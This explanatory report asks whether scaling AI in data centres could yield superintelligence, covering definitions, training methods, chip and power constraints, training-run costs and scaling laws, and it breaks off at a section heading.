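# Could a Superintelligence Be Built in a Data Centre, and What Would Building It Involve?

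## What would count as superintelligence, and what the data-centre approach is

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that would outperform people at almost every sort of intellectual work, from proving theorems to running a company. It goes well beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system that roughly matches a typical person on most intellectual tasks. Nobody has built an ASI. The companies that hope to, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly train very large neural networks on large numbers of chips in data centres, then run many copies of the result. Whether this approach could work depends partly on what "superintelligence" means, and some writers' definitions require much more than others.

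### Where to set the bar

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of superintelligence in the book *Superintelligence* (2014): an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats this wording. Bostrom's similar definition from the 1990s, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, required an intellect far ahead of the best human minds in nearly every field, including general wisdom and social skills. In a longer passage from the 2014 book, reproduced in *AI as IA* (2025), Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance alone, setting aside how it works inside and whether it has conscious experience. The problem is that the definition puts no numbers on "greatly" or "virtually all".

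*Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, sets out "Levels of AGI" that rate a system's performance against adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median adult in that group, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms every human. The levels also rate generality, the range of tasks on which the system performs at a given level. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, counts as superhuman but narrow. A system that was superhuman across a wide range of non-physical tasks would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI). Morris and colleagues decline to fix the share of tasks that a system must pass, but they expect it to be very high and still below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too.

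Beating every individual is a modest target compared with what people achieve in groups. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report published in June 2026 and since updated, instead compares the machine with whole organisations. One AI may run as millions of instances at once, and it is hard to say whether that is an individual or a crowd, so the report measures it against the best that a crowd of people could do. It defines an ASI as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, the machine would have to outperform 200,000 person-years of work in about a year.

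The date limits which tools people can use. People with better tools can do more, and people with unlimited tools could first build an ASI and then have it solve the problem. Nobody can assemble the comparison group, so this standard is more useful as a thought experiment about how high to aim than as a test.

Some people in the industry set a lower bar than DeepMind's. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Each copy of the model has only to outperform the best individuals. All the copies together, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", would come closer to DeepMind's bar.

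The choice matters a great deal when a system's abilities are uneven. AI produced some remarkable mathematics in 2026, including a proof, which Genewein and colleagues mention, that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. Yet Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, met a professional's standard on only 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index test, according to the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. These results came from different companies' systems, but suppose that one system had achieved both.

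The system is not a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, because office work is a domain of interest and the system does not exceed people there. Bostrom also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligence, and *AI as IA* gives the chess computer Deep Blue as an example, so the system might qualify within mathematics. Morris and colleagues would probably rate it superhuman for some of its mathematics. But its general rating would follow the level it reaches on most tasks, and a system that falls short of the professional in more than half of its projects may not even be a Competent AGI. The index covers only one kind of work, so this is suggestive at best. On the DeepMind bar, the proof could perhaps count as a pass on one problem, since a whole research community had left the question open for more than ten years, but the bar requires a pass on virtually all problems.

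Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey of AI researchers and theorists asked about machines that greatly surpass every human "in most professions". Bostrom's 2014 book, for which the survey was gathering answers, requires this in virtually all domains. A system that greatly surpassed everyone in most occupations but still did some office work badly would therefore be superintelligent by the survey's definition but not by the book's. It seems wise to keep the abbreviation ASI for DeepMind's demanding sense, and to say so wherever someone means less.

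### The recipe

A neural network is, in effect, a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Its loss is the average error of its next-token predictions on text it has not seen, so lower is better. Engineers measure the amount of computation used in training in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training runs on accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs that carry out huge numbers of these operations in parallel.

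The first stage is pretraining. The network repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of data, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly each time to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user wants.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a piece of software, a verifier scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This stage used to be a minor final step, but Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, training after pretraining has begun to use as much compute as pretraining itself, and in some cases more.

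In the last stage, developers deploy the model as an agent. They freeze its parameters and run it in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. They can also use more compute while the model works, for instance on longer reasoning or on several attempts at the same problem. Amodei expects that the data-centre hardware used to train a powerful model could then run millions of instances of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

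A decade and a half ago, the ingredients of today's approach did not stand out to experts from the alternatives. When Müller and Bostrom asked experts which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs, 39.6% chose artificial neural networks, 37.3% faster hardware and 35.5% large datasets. Cognitive science led with 47.9%, and almost a third chose a method that was still completely unknown. Respondents could choose several options, so not choosing one did not mean rejecting it.

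### Three questions that people run together

When people argue about whether "this approach" can reach ASI, they are often answering different questions.

One question is whether today's methods would produce superintelligence if companies only scaled them up, with more parameters, data and chips. Amodei points to a decade in which AI systems became predictably better as developers added compute and training tasks, and infers that, if the trend holds, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. That record is weaker evidence for scale alone than it looks, because developers also kept changing their methods as they scaled up. By contrast, Genewein and colleagues describe a "relatively broad consensus" that present methods are insufficient even for AGI, a far lower bar than ASI. They cite no survey, so this is best read as an informed impression from inside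 a leading laboratory.

Another question is whether the recipe would suffice at larger scale with some additions. Researchers are working on models that keep learning after training, much longer working memory, sounder decisions in interactive settings, and world models, which are internal models of how an environment changes that a system can use to plan. Genewein and colleagues think AGI will require some of these additions. They treat such work as an evolution of the current paradigm, because a large research community already pursues it with the biggest models. They reserve the term "paradigm shift" for more drastic changes, such as a completely new architecture or training procedure. Where to draw the line is a matter of judgement, so if a future system reached ASI with half of the parts of today's models replaced, enthusiasts and critics of those models could both plausibly say they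 were right.

The remaining question is whether software of any design, running in a data centre, could be superintelligent. The answer depends on what can be computed, and has little to do with language models. According to a widely accepted conjecture, a Turing machine, an idealised computer, could simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. Brains are physical, so on this view some program could do what a brain does. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees. In Genewein and colleagues' summary, he proposes that an understanding of consciousness may require new physics that no computer can reproduce. Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't establish what such a program would cost to run, and the program might need more chips than anyone could build.

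The answers are connected, but only in one direction. If scale alone is enough, then scale with additions is also enough, and some program can be superintelligent. If no program can be superintelligent, neither approach can work. But faults in today's models are evidence mainly about whether scale alone is enough, and hardly at all about what programs in general can do. Likewise, the fact that brains are physical is no reason to expect the next, larger training run to succeed.

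### Why machines might go past human level

People who expect programs to surpass humans, not just match them, usually argue that digital systems have several properties that improve with more or better hardware, and that brains cannot acquire these properties in the same way.

Speed is the most familiar advantage. Current models can take in several books within seconds, and more compute can help a system reason faster or follow more lines of thought at once. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, reports that electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. These figures overstate the machine's advantage, since a single thought may take far more electronic steps than neural ones. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 100 times human speed for a whole model is a more sensible guide.

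An operator can copy a trained model exactly, including its memory state, and can pause it, back it up, or move it to a better computer. A surgeon, by contrast, takes decades to train and cannot pass the skill on intact. But adding copies is not equivalent to making one copy faster. In the reading-group summary's example, a person working ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one.

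Memory is another advantage, and current models already retain large parts of the internet. Instances can also learn from one another. An operator can store what one instance saw and did and use it to train the others, and instances with identical networks can pool their parameter updates directly. Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of someone else's actions may not contain enough information about causes for a learner to make good decisions from it.

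Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does what people do, but faster; collective superintelligence joins many smaller intellects; and quality superintelligence manages intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all. Fast hardware and cheap copies support the first two quite directly. The case for the third rests more on analogy, mainly to the gap between humans and other animals. But DeepMind's bar for ASI may not require quality superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would amount to ASI even if none were individually cleverer than a person.

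Digital machines may also have disadvantages. Analogue computation, such as the brain's, could in principle use less energy. Genewein and colleagues relay an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate only slowly, and that machines with fast input and output may never need to form them. Models seem to learn many human abstractions from human writing, but it is unclear whether that is enough. Genewein and colleagues still think it unlikely that AI, or at least AI collectives, would level off near human intelligence. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey leaned the same way. Their median estimate was a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of a machine that could do most human jobs, and a 10% chance within two years. The most-cited AI researchers among them gave lower estimates, of 50% and 5%.

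### Four pathways

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways in which AI might get from AGI to ASI:

- Scaling: developers keep enlarging models, data and compute, as they have for the past decade.
- New paradigms: researchers find architectures or ways of learning that depart sharply from today's and make better use of data, compute or energy.
- Collectives: many AGI agents work together, under central direction or through something like a market, and achieve as a group what none could alone.
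- Recursive improvement: AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, which then speed it up further.

All four pathways can run in parallel, and progress on one may speed up the others. For example, a more efficient architecture would let a company run a larger collective on the same chips, and that collective might then do research on the next architecture. Scaling is the easiest pathway to forecast because only it has a historical record to which researchers can fit a model, but even there it is uncertain how much capability each further increase in compute will add.

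## The data centre: chips, power and the size of a training run

Scaling is the easiest of the four pathways to picture, because much of it is construction. A large training run is a single calculation that runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerator chips for weeks or months. Its size depends on how many chips a company can buy, power and connect, and on how much time those chips spend calculating instead of waiting for data.

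### Splitting one model over many chips

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory. A trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. Training typically needs about eight times as much, because the algorithm also stores a gradient for every parameter (the direction and amount by which to adjust it), a more precise copy of the parameters and some running averages. An Nvidia H100, the accelerator analysts use as a unit of measurement, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing all of this would take about 200 H100s.

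Engineers divide the work in four ways, and usually combine them:

- Data parallelism: many replicas of the model each process a different part of the training data. After every step the replicas pool their gradients, so that they all make the same update and stay identical.
- Tensor parallelism: several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer of the network. They typically exchange partial results four times per layer in each step, twice as data moves forward through the network and twice as corrections move back.
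- Pipeline parallelism: each group of chips holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its output to the next group. The later groups have nothing to do until the first results arrive, so engineers cut the data into small pieces that follow one another closely.
- Expert parallelism: many large models contain separate sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Different chips hold different experts, so data about each token must travel to the right chips and back.

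Distance slows some of these methods much more than others. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a signal takes 1 to 10 microseconds to cross a tightly connected region of Meta's network. A signal to a site 100 km away takes at least 500 microseconds, the time light needs to travel that far through glass fibre. Tensor parallelism in a model with 100 layers requires 400 exchanges in sequence. These add 4 milliseconds of delay at 10 microseconds each, but at least 200 milliseconds if the chips are 100 km apart. Most of the chips would be idle for most of that time.

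Replicas that pool gradients once per step can tolerate the longer delay, but they must exchange a lot of data. A trillion gradients at two bytes each would take 16 seconds to cross a one-terabit-per-second link. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism within a rack or building where they can, and use data parallelism over longer distances.

Chips can also sit idle while data arrives from their own memory. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second but can fetch only about 3.35×10^12 bytes per second, so it must perform roughly 300 operations per byte fetched to run at full speed. Pretraining reaches this ratio fairly easily because the chip applies each parameter it fetches to thousands of tokens at once. When a model writes text, it produces tokens one at a time, and the chips must fetch the parameters again for each one. Serving many users together helps, but the research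 institute Epoch AI notes that memory bandwidth is often the bottleneck when companies run trained models.

Reinforcement learning requires the model to generate a lot of text, because it has to produce its attempts before they can be scored. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that chips achieve 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and much less in reinforcement learning.

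### A one-gigawatt run

Take a site with one gigawatt of power for its computing equipment. At 2 kilowatts per accelerator, including each chip's share of the servers and network, that is enough for 500,000 accelerators. Let each have a peak speed of 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second, and let the run achieve 40% of that peak for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

500,000 × 2.5×10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 4×10^27 FLOP

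The 40% figure is a little optimistic. Denain and Wu's range would give 1.6 to 3.8×10^27 FLOP, although they chose it for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections.

Sites of this size now exist. The example corresponds to about 1.26 million H100s. The table compares it with the five largest sites by computing power, using current estimates from Epoch AI. The last column applies the example's 40% and 100 days to each site.

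| Site | Computing equipment's power (MW) | H100 equivalents | 100-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-gigawatt example | 1,000 | 1,260,000 | 4×10^27 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 5×10^27 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 3.5×10^27 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 2.8×10^27 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 | 2.6×10^27 |
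| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 2.6×10^27 |

These figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and they can change quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, gave Colossus 2 only 946 MW and ranked it behind New Carlisle. Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It also notes that owners can divide a site among many jobs and customers, so the last column shows what a site could do if one training run used all of it.

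The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. It took about 5×10^26 FLOP, an eighth as much as the example. Developers rarely publish the compute used to train their newest models, so the largest run so far is probably bigger. Epoch finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued after Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would take between 5×10^27 and 6×10^27 FLOP, somewhat more than the example.

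Epoch puts the capital cost of New Carlisle at about $35 billion. If an owner wrote off the site over four years, the example's 100 days of use would cost about $2.4 billion, and 2.4 terawatt-hours of electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $170 million. These costs are in line with the projections of $1–3 billion per model for late 2027 cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability.

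The final run is also the smaller part of a developer's spending on research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. At those ratios, a company that spent $2.4 billion on a final run would spend $10–25 billion on research compute in total.

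### How fast the hardware is growing

OpenAI's computing capacity rose from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Its computing power rose faster, about 17-fold, because the chips improved, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

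Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The ratio of these rates suggests that computing per watt at the largest sites grows about 1.4-fold a year.

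Neither rate matches the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Companies have partly made up the difference by training for longer, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the scaling since 2018. But Epoch estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who waited could start with better chips and methods and still finish sooner. Once runs reach that length, training compute will grow more slowly unless developers use more chips for each run. They have some room to do so, since Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

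### What could slow it down

Electricity is the most visible constraint. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres will double their consumption to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase (reported by Asianet Newsable in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). The one-gigawatt run would use about half a percent of what data centres now consume in a year, so the world has enough electricity for it, but getting a gigawatt to one place is difficult. The agency describes long delays in grid connections. It also says that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support, and it does not expect developers to complete them all.

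Construction has slipped behind some forecasts. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected four sites to pass 1 GW of total power, including cooling, between January and May 2026: New Carlisle, Colossus 2, Microsoft's site near Atlanta and Prometheus. Total power is typically about 1.3 times the power of the computing equipment. On that ratio and Epoch's current estimates, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 have passed 1 GW, but the other two probably had not by late November 2026. A delay of several months matters little by 2030, but it suggests that announced dates are optimistic.

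The supply of AI chips depends more on memory and packaging than on making the processors themselves. An AI accelerator combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, using an advanced packaging process called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Chip designers could in principle get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers, but more packaging and memory require new production lines.

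CoWoS capacity has grown quickly, from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Memory now looks like the tighter constraint. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026) finds that memory's share of component spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, and memory prices jumped again in early 2026.

Funding is another possible limit. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital investment in 2025, 84% more than the year before, and Quartz (2026) reports projections of $600–700 billion for 2026. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep increasing their spending. Epoch concluded in an August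 study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That seems right for the next year or two, but spending cannot grow at 84% a year for long without much higher revenue from AI.

Even a company with unlimited chips and power could not make a training run arbitrarily short, because training steps happen one after another and each must pass through the model's layers in order, forward and then backward. If a run uses D tokens in batches of B tokens, on a model with L layers, and each layer adds a delay t in each direction, the run takes at least (D/B) × 2L × t. This minimum tends to be longer for larger runs, which tend to use more tokens and deeper models. Bigger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond some size, increasing the batch further stops helping the model learn.

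Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled this problem in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024). They found that, in a three-month run, data movement would begin to reduce utilisation substantially above about 10^28 FLOP, and that runs above about 10^31 FLOP would be infeasible. They expected training compute to reach the first threshold in about three years. That estimate still looks about right, since the one-gigawatt run is already within a factor of three of that threshold.

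But their figures were based on the hardware of the time. Nvidia has since moved from servers that tightly link 8 chips to racks that link 72, which keeps more traffic on fast connections. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also noted that larger batches or wider, shallower models would allow much larger runs. The lower threshold is best understood as the point where engineering gets harder, and it could change.

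### Distant sites and orbit

Developers can avoid the limits of a single grid connection by training across several sites, and they already do this to some extent. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 among the models trained on more than one cluster.

Meta's Prometheus is spread over a wider area. Kan and colleagues describe it as 27 data centres on six campuses, five of them within 6 km of one another and the sixth 75–80 km away. A dedicated network with a capacity of about 22 petabits per second joins them. That capacity solves the problem of volume, since 2 terabytes of gradients would cross the network in about a millisecond if a run could use all of it, but it cannot remove the delay caused by distance. Kan and colleagues expect Meta to keep the pretraining of a model within one region and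 spread reinforcement learning much more widely, because separate sites can generate and score attempts without waiting for each other at every step. Meta plans to link other campuses up to 2,000 km apart.

Some companies would like to power their data centres without the grid. Google's Project Suncatcher, announced in November 2025, would put the company's accelerators on solar-powered satellites that communicate by laser. In a suitable orbit the panels are in sunlight nearly all the time, and Google estimates they could produce up to eight times as much energy as on the ground. The satellites would have to fly close together, within a kilometre or so, for the laser links to match the connections inside a data centre.

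Cooling is harder in orbit than on Earth because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A flat radiator at 27 °C that emits from both sides sheds at most about 0.9 kilowatts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiators and roughly three square kilometres of solar panels. Google's economic case for orbital data centres depends on launch prices falling to around $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. On that timetable, they would contribute little to training before 2030.

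### Epoch's forecast for 2030

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with power and chip supply as the tightest constraints. According to its power estimates, as restated in *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a single site of 1–5 GW could support a training run of 10^28 to 3×10^29 FLOP, and linked sites with a combined 2–45 GW could support one of 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 FLOP.

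Two years later, the forecast is holding up reasonably well. Single sites reached the bottom of the 1–5 GW range about four years early. A training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4 did, and if training compute grows fourfold a year, a run of that size would arrive in late 2029.

A run of 2×10^29 FLOP is 50 times the one-gigawatt example, so on today's chips it would take 50 GW for 100 days. If computing per watt keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, the same run would need about 13 GW by the end of 2030, or about 5 GW if it were spread over nine months. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 GW in 2028. Even the nine-month run would therefore need a site about twice that size or several large sites linked together.

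Known plans also fall somewhat short of the recent trend. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach the equivalent of 5 to 6 million H100s by January 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI listed for that date in June 2026, Meta's Hyperion, would have the equivalent of 3.7 million. This shortfall may not mean much, because builders can now go from empty land to a working site in under two years, so some sites for 2028 may not have been visible yet. A training run of 2×10^29 FLOP by 2030 seems achievable, but developers would have to train across sites on a scale that none has yet demonstrated publicly.

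### Do giant sites still matter?

Glenn Lockwood, who helped to design training clusters at Microsoft and now works at the data company VAST, argues in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026) that developers do not need such machines. He thinks GPT-4.5, the huge model that OpenAI released in February 2025, showed the industry that making models bigger had become an expensive way to improve them. OpenAI charged 15 times as much per token for it as for its mainstream model and withdrew it from developers within months. OpenAI's first reasoning model, however, was a great success, and Lockwood infers from the timing that it was trained on a smaller, older cluster. In his view, companies are still building giant sites mainly because they planned them in 2023, when making models bigger seemed the obvious way to improve them.

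How companies now use compute supports part of this argument. Genewein and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning has grown to rival pretraining as a use of compute. It is easy to spread across sites, as is serving users, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If final training runs took a tenth of the other half, as they did in 2024, they used only about 5% of the total.

That average is misleading, though, because a training run is concentrated in time. If a company with OpenAI's 1.9 GW used 5% of a year's compute in 100 days, the run would occupy roughly 350 MW. Lockwood himself explains that developers want to shorten runs so that engineers discover failures sooner. With data parallelism, a job that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs takes about three days on 100,000. His records of a couple of dozen production runs suggest that developers now prefer moderately sized models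 and clusters, but it is unclear how many of those runs were at the frontier.

There are other explanations for what happened in 2025. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5 because reinforcement learning on a very large model would have needed more experiments and high-quality tasks than OpenAI could prepare before competitors pulled ahead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not much better than smaller rivals despite its enormous pretraining. Some observers blamed weaker algorithms rather than scale.

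Sunk costs cannot explain all of the construction either. OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico, planned at 1.75 GW, first appears in Epoch AI's records in October 2025, well after GPT-4.5 had disappointed. Its owners may want it mostly for serving users, but that would give them less reason to put so much capacity in one place, unless land and power were easier to secure that way.

Lockwood is probably right that most AI compute no longer needs to sit in one giant machine, but the largest training runs may still need one, because pretraining still works best within a single region. The value of a gigawatt site for training therefore depends heavily on how much a model improves when its developer uses more compute for pretraining.

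## Pretraining: what more compute buys

Pretraining a model with more compute makes it better at predicting text, and researchers can forecast the improvement fairly well. Forecasting what the model will be able to do is much harder. OpenAI and Anthropic published some of the best evidence on both points, the loss records of their models, only in November and December 2026.

### How to calculate loss

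At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Raschka uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how researchers score these predictions. Suppose that each word is one token, and that a model gives "really" a probability of 5% after "I", "like" 40% after "I really", and "chocolate" 2% after "I really like". The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability:

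−ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00  −ln 0.40 ≈ 0.92  −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.91

The average, 2.61, is the model's cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity, on the sentence. Since e^2.61 is about 13.6, the model's uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among 14 equally likely words. Even the best possible predictor would have some loss on real text, because writers are not fully predictable.

Lowering this average over trillions of tokens can teach a model much more than grammar. A model that can multiply will better predict the digits after "17 × 24 =", and one that can follow a proof or find the bug in a program will better predict the text that follows. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor or a compressor. The two are equivalent because a token takes fewer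 bits to store when the model assigns it a higher probability.

### The scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, from work at OpenAI. They trained many models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters and plotted the loss against model size, data and compute on logarithmic axes. The points lay close to straight lines across several orders of magnitude. They concluded from these lines that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

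Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models. In one method, they trained models of many sizes with the same amount of compute and looked for the size with the lowest loss. They found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. They thought the earlier study had undervalued data partly because it did not adapt the learning rate, the size of each parameter adjustment, to the length of each run. To test their finding, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much compute as an earlier DeepMind model four times its size and did better on most benchmarks. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb.

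Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024 because the published constants did not match the data well. They obtained roughly E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. These values are specific to the web text in DeepMind's experiments.

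The compute C for a training run is approximately 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as data moves forward through the network, and in about four more operations as corrections move back. In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters that the model uses for a given token.

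Now take the one-gigawatt run, with its 4×10^27 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so:

6 × N × 20N = 4×10^27, which gives N ≈ 5.8×10^12 and D ≈ 1.2×10^14

That is about 6 trillion parameters and 120 trillion tokens. With the refitted constants, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.85, against 1.97 for Chinchilla. Almost 7,000 times as much compute would lower the loss by only 0.12, but it would shrink the gap between the loss and its floor, E, from 0.16 to 0.03. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining gap. The 2×10^29 FLOP run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030 would halve the 0.03 gap.

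This extrapolates the formula thousands of times beyond the training runs it was fitted to, so the second decimal place is not very reliable. Genewein and colleagues describe scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, but also note cases where simple versions fail.

### Why developers train smaller models for longer

Few developers would follow the 20-to-1 rule today. It gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, so a smaller model needs less compute each time someone uses it, and less to train by reinforcement learning. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), frontier models train on up to 100 times more data, relative to their size, than the rule gives.

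At that extreme, the one-gigawatt run would produce a model of about 580 billion parameters from 1.2 quadrillion tokens. Under the formula, its loss would be 1.863, only 0.013 higher than the balanced model's. A balanced run could reach the same loss with 6×10^26 FLOP, about a seventh of the compute, but its model would have 2.2 trillion parameters and need nearly four times as much compute to generate each token. The smaller model would therefore make up for its extra training compute after generating about a quadrillion tokens, or roughly 9,000 a day for each of 300 million users over a year. In practice it would probably do so sooner, since chips generate text less efficiently than they train.

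### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Researchers also find ways to reach the same performance with less compute. This progress in algorithmic efficiency works like acquiring more chips. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by these efficiency gains.

Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three factors. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, while algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold:

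1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

They round this down to tenfold a year. If that rate held for a decade, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion. They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the true rate could be significantly higher or lower, although they place their figure at the low end of published estimates. Estimates of the efficiency factor vary most. They cite one of sixfold a year, which would give thirtyfold annual growth in effective compute when combined with Epoch AI's figure of fivefold annual growth in training compute.

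Patel and Han's own experiments suggest the opposite. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, which is less than a doubling each year.

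Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, though, so their results probably understate the gains at the frontier. They think better architectures helped mainly by making very large runs possible. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. When gains depend on scale, multiplying hardware growth by algorithmic progress is only an approximation, because some of the algorithmic progress would disappear if the hardware stopped growing.

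*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes a December 2026 post in which McCandlish, now at Anthropic, revealed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That is less than a fifth of what Grok 4 took in 2025 and less than a fortieth of the one-gigawatt run. Anthropic still needs a lot of hardware for its other research, but this suggests that the size of the final run is a poor guide to how good a model is.

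### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured
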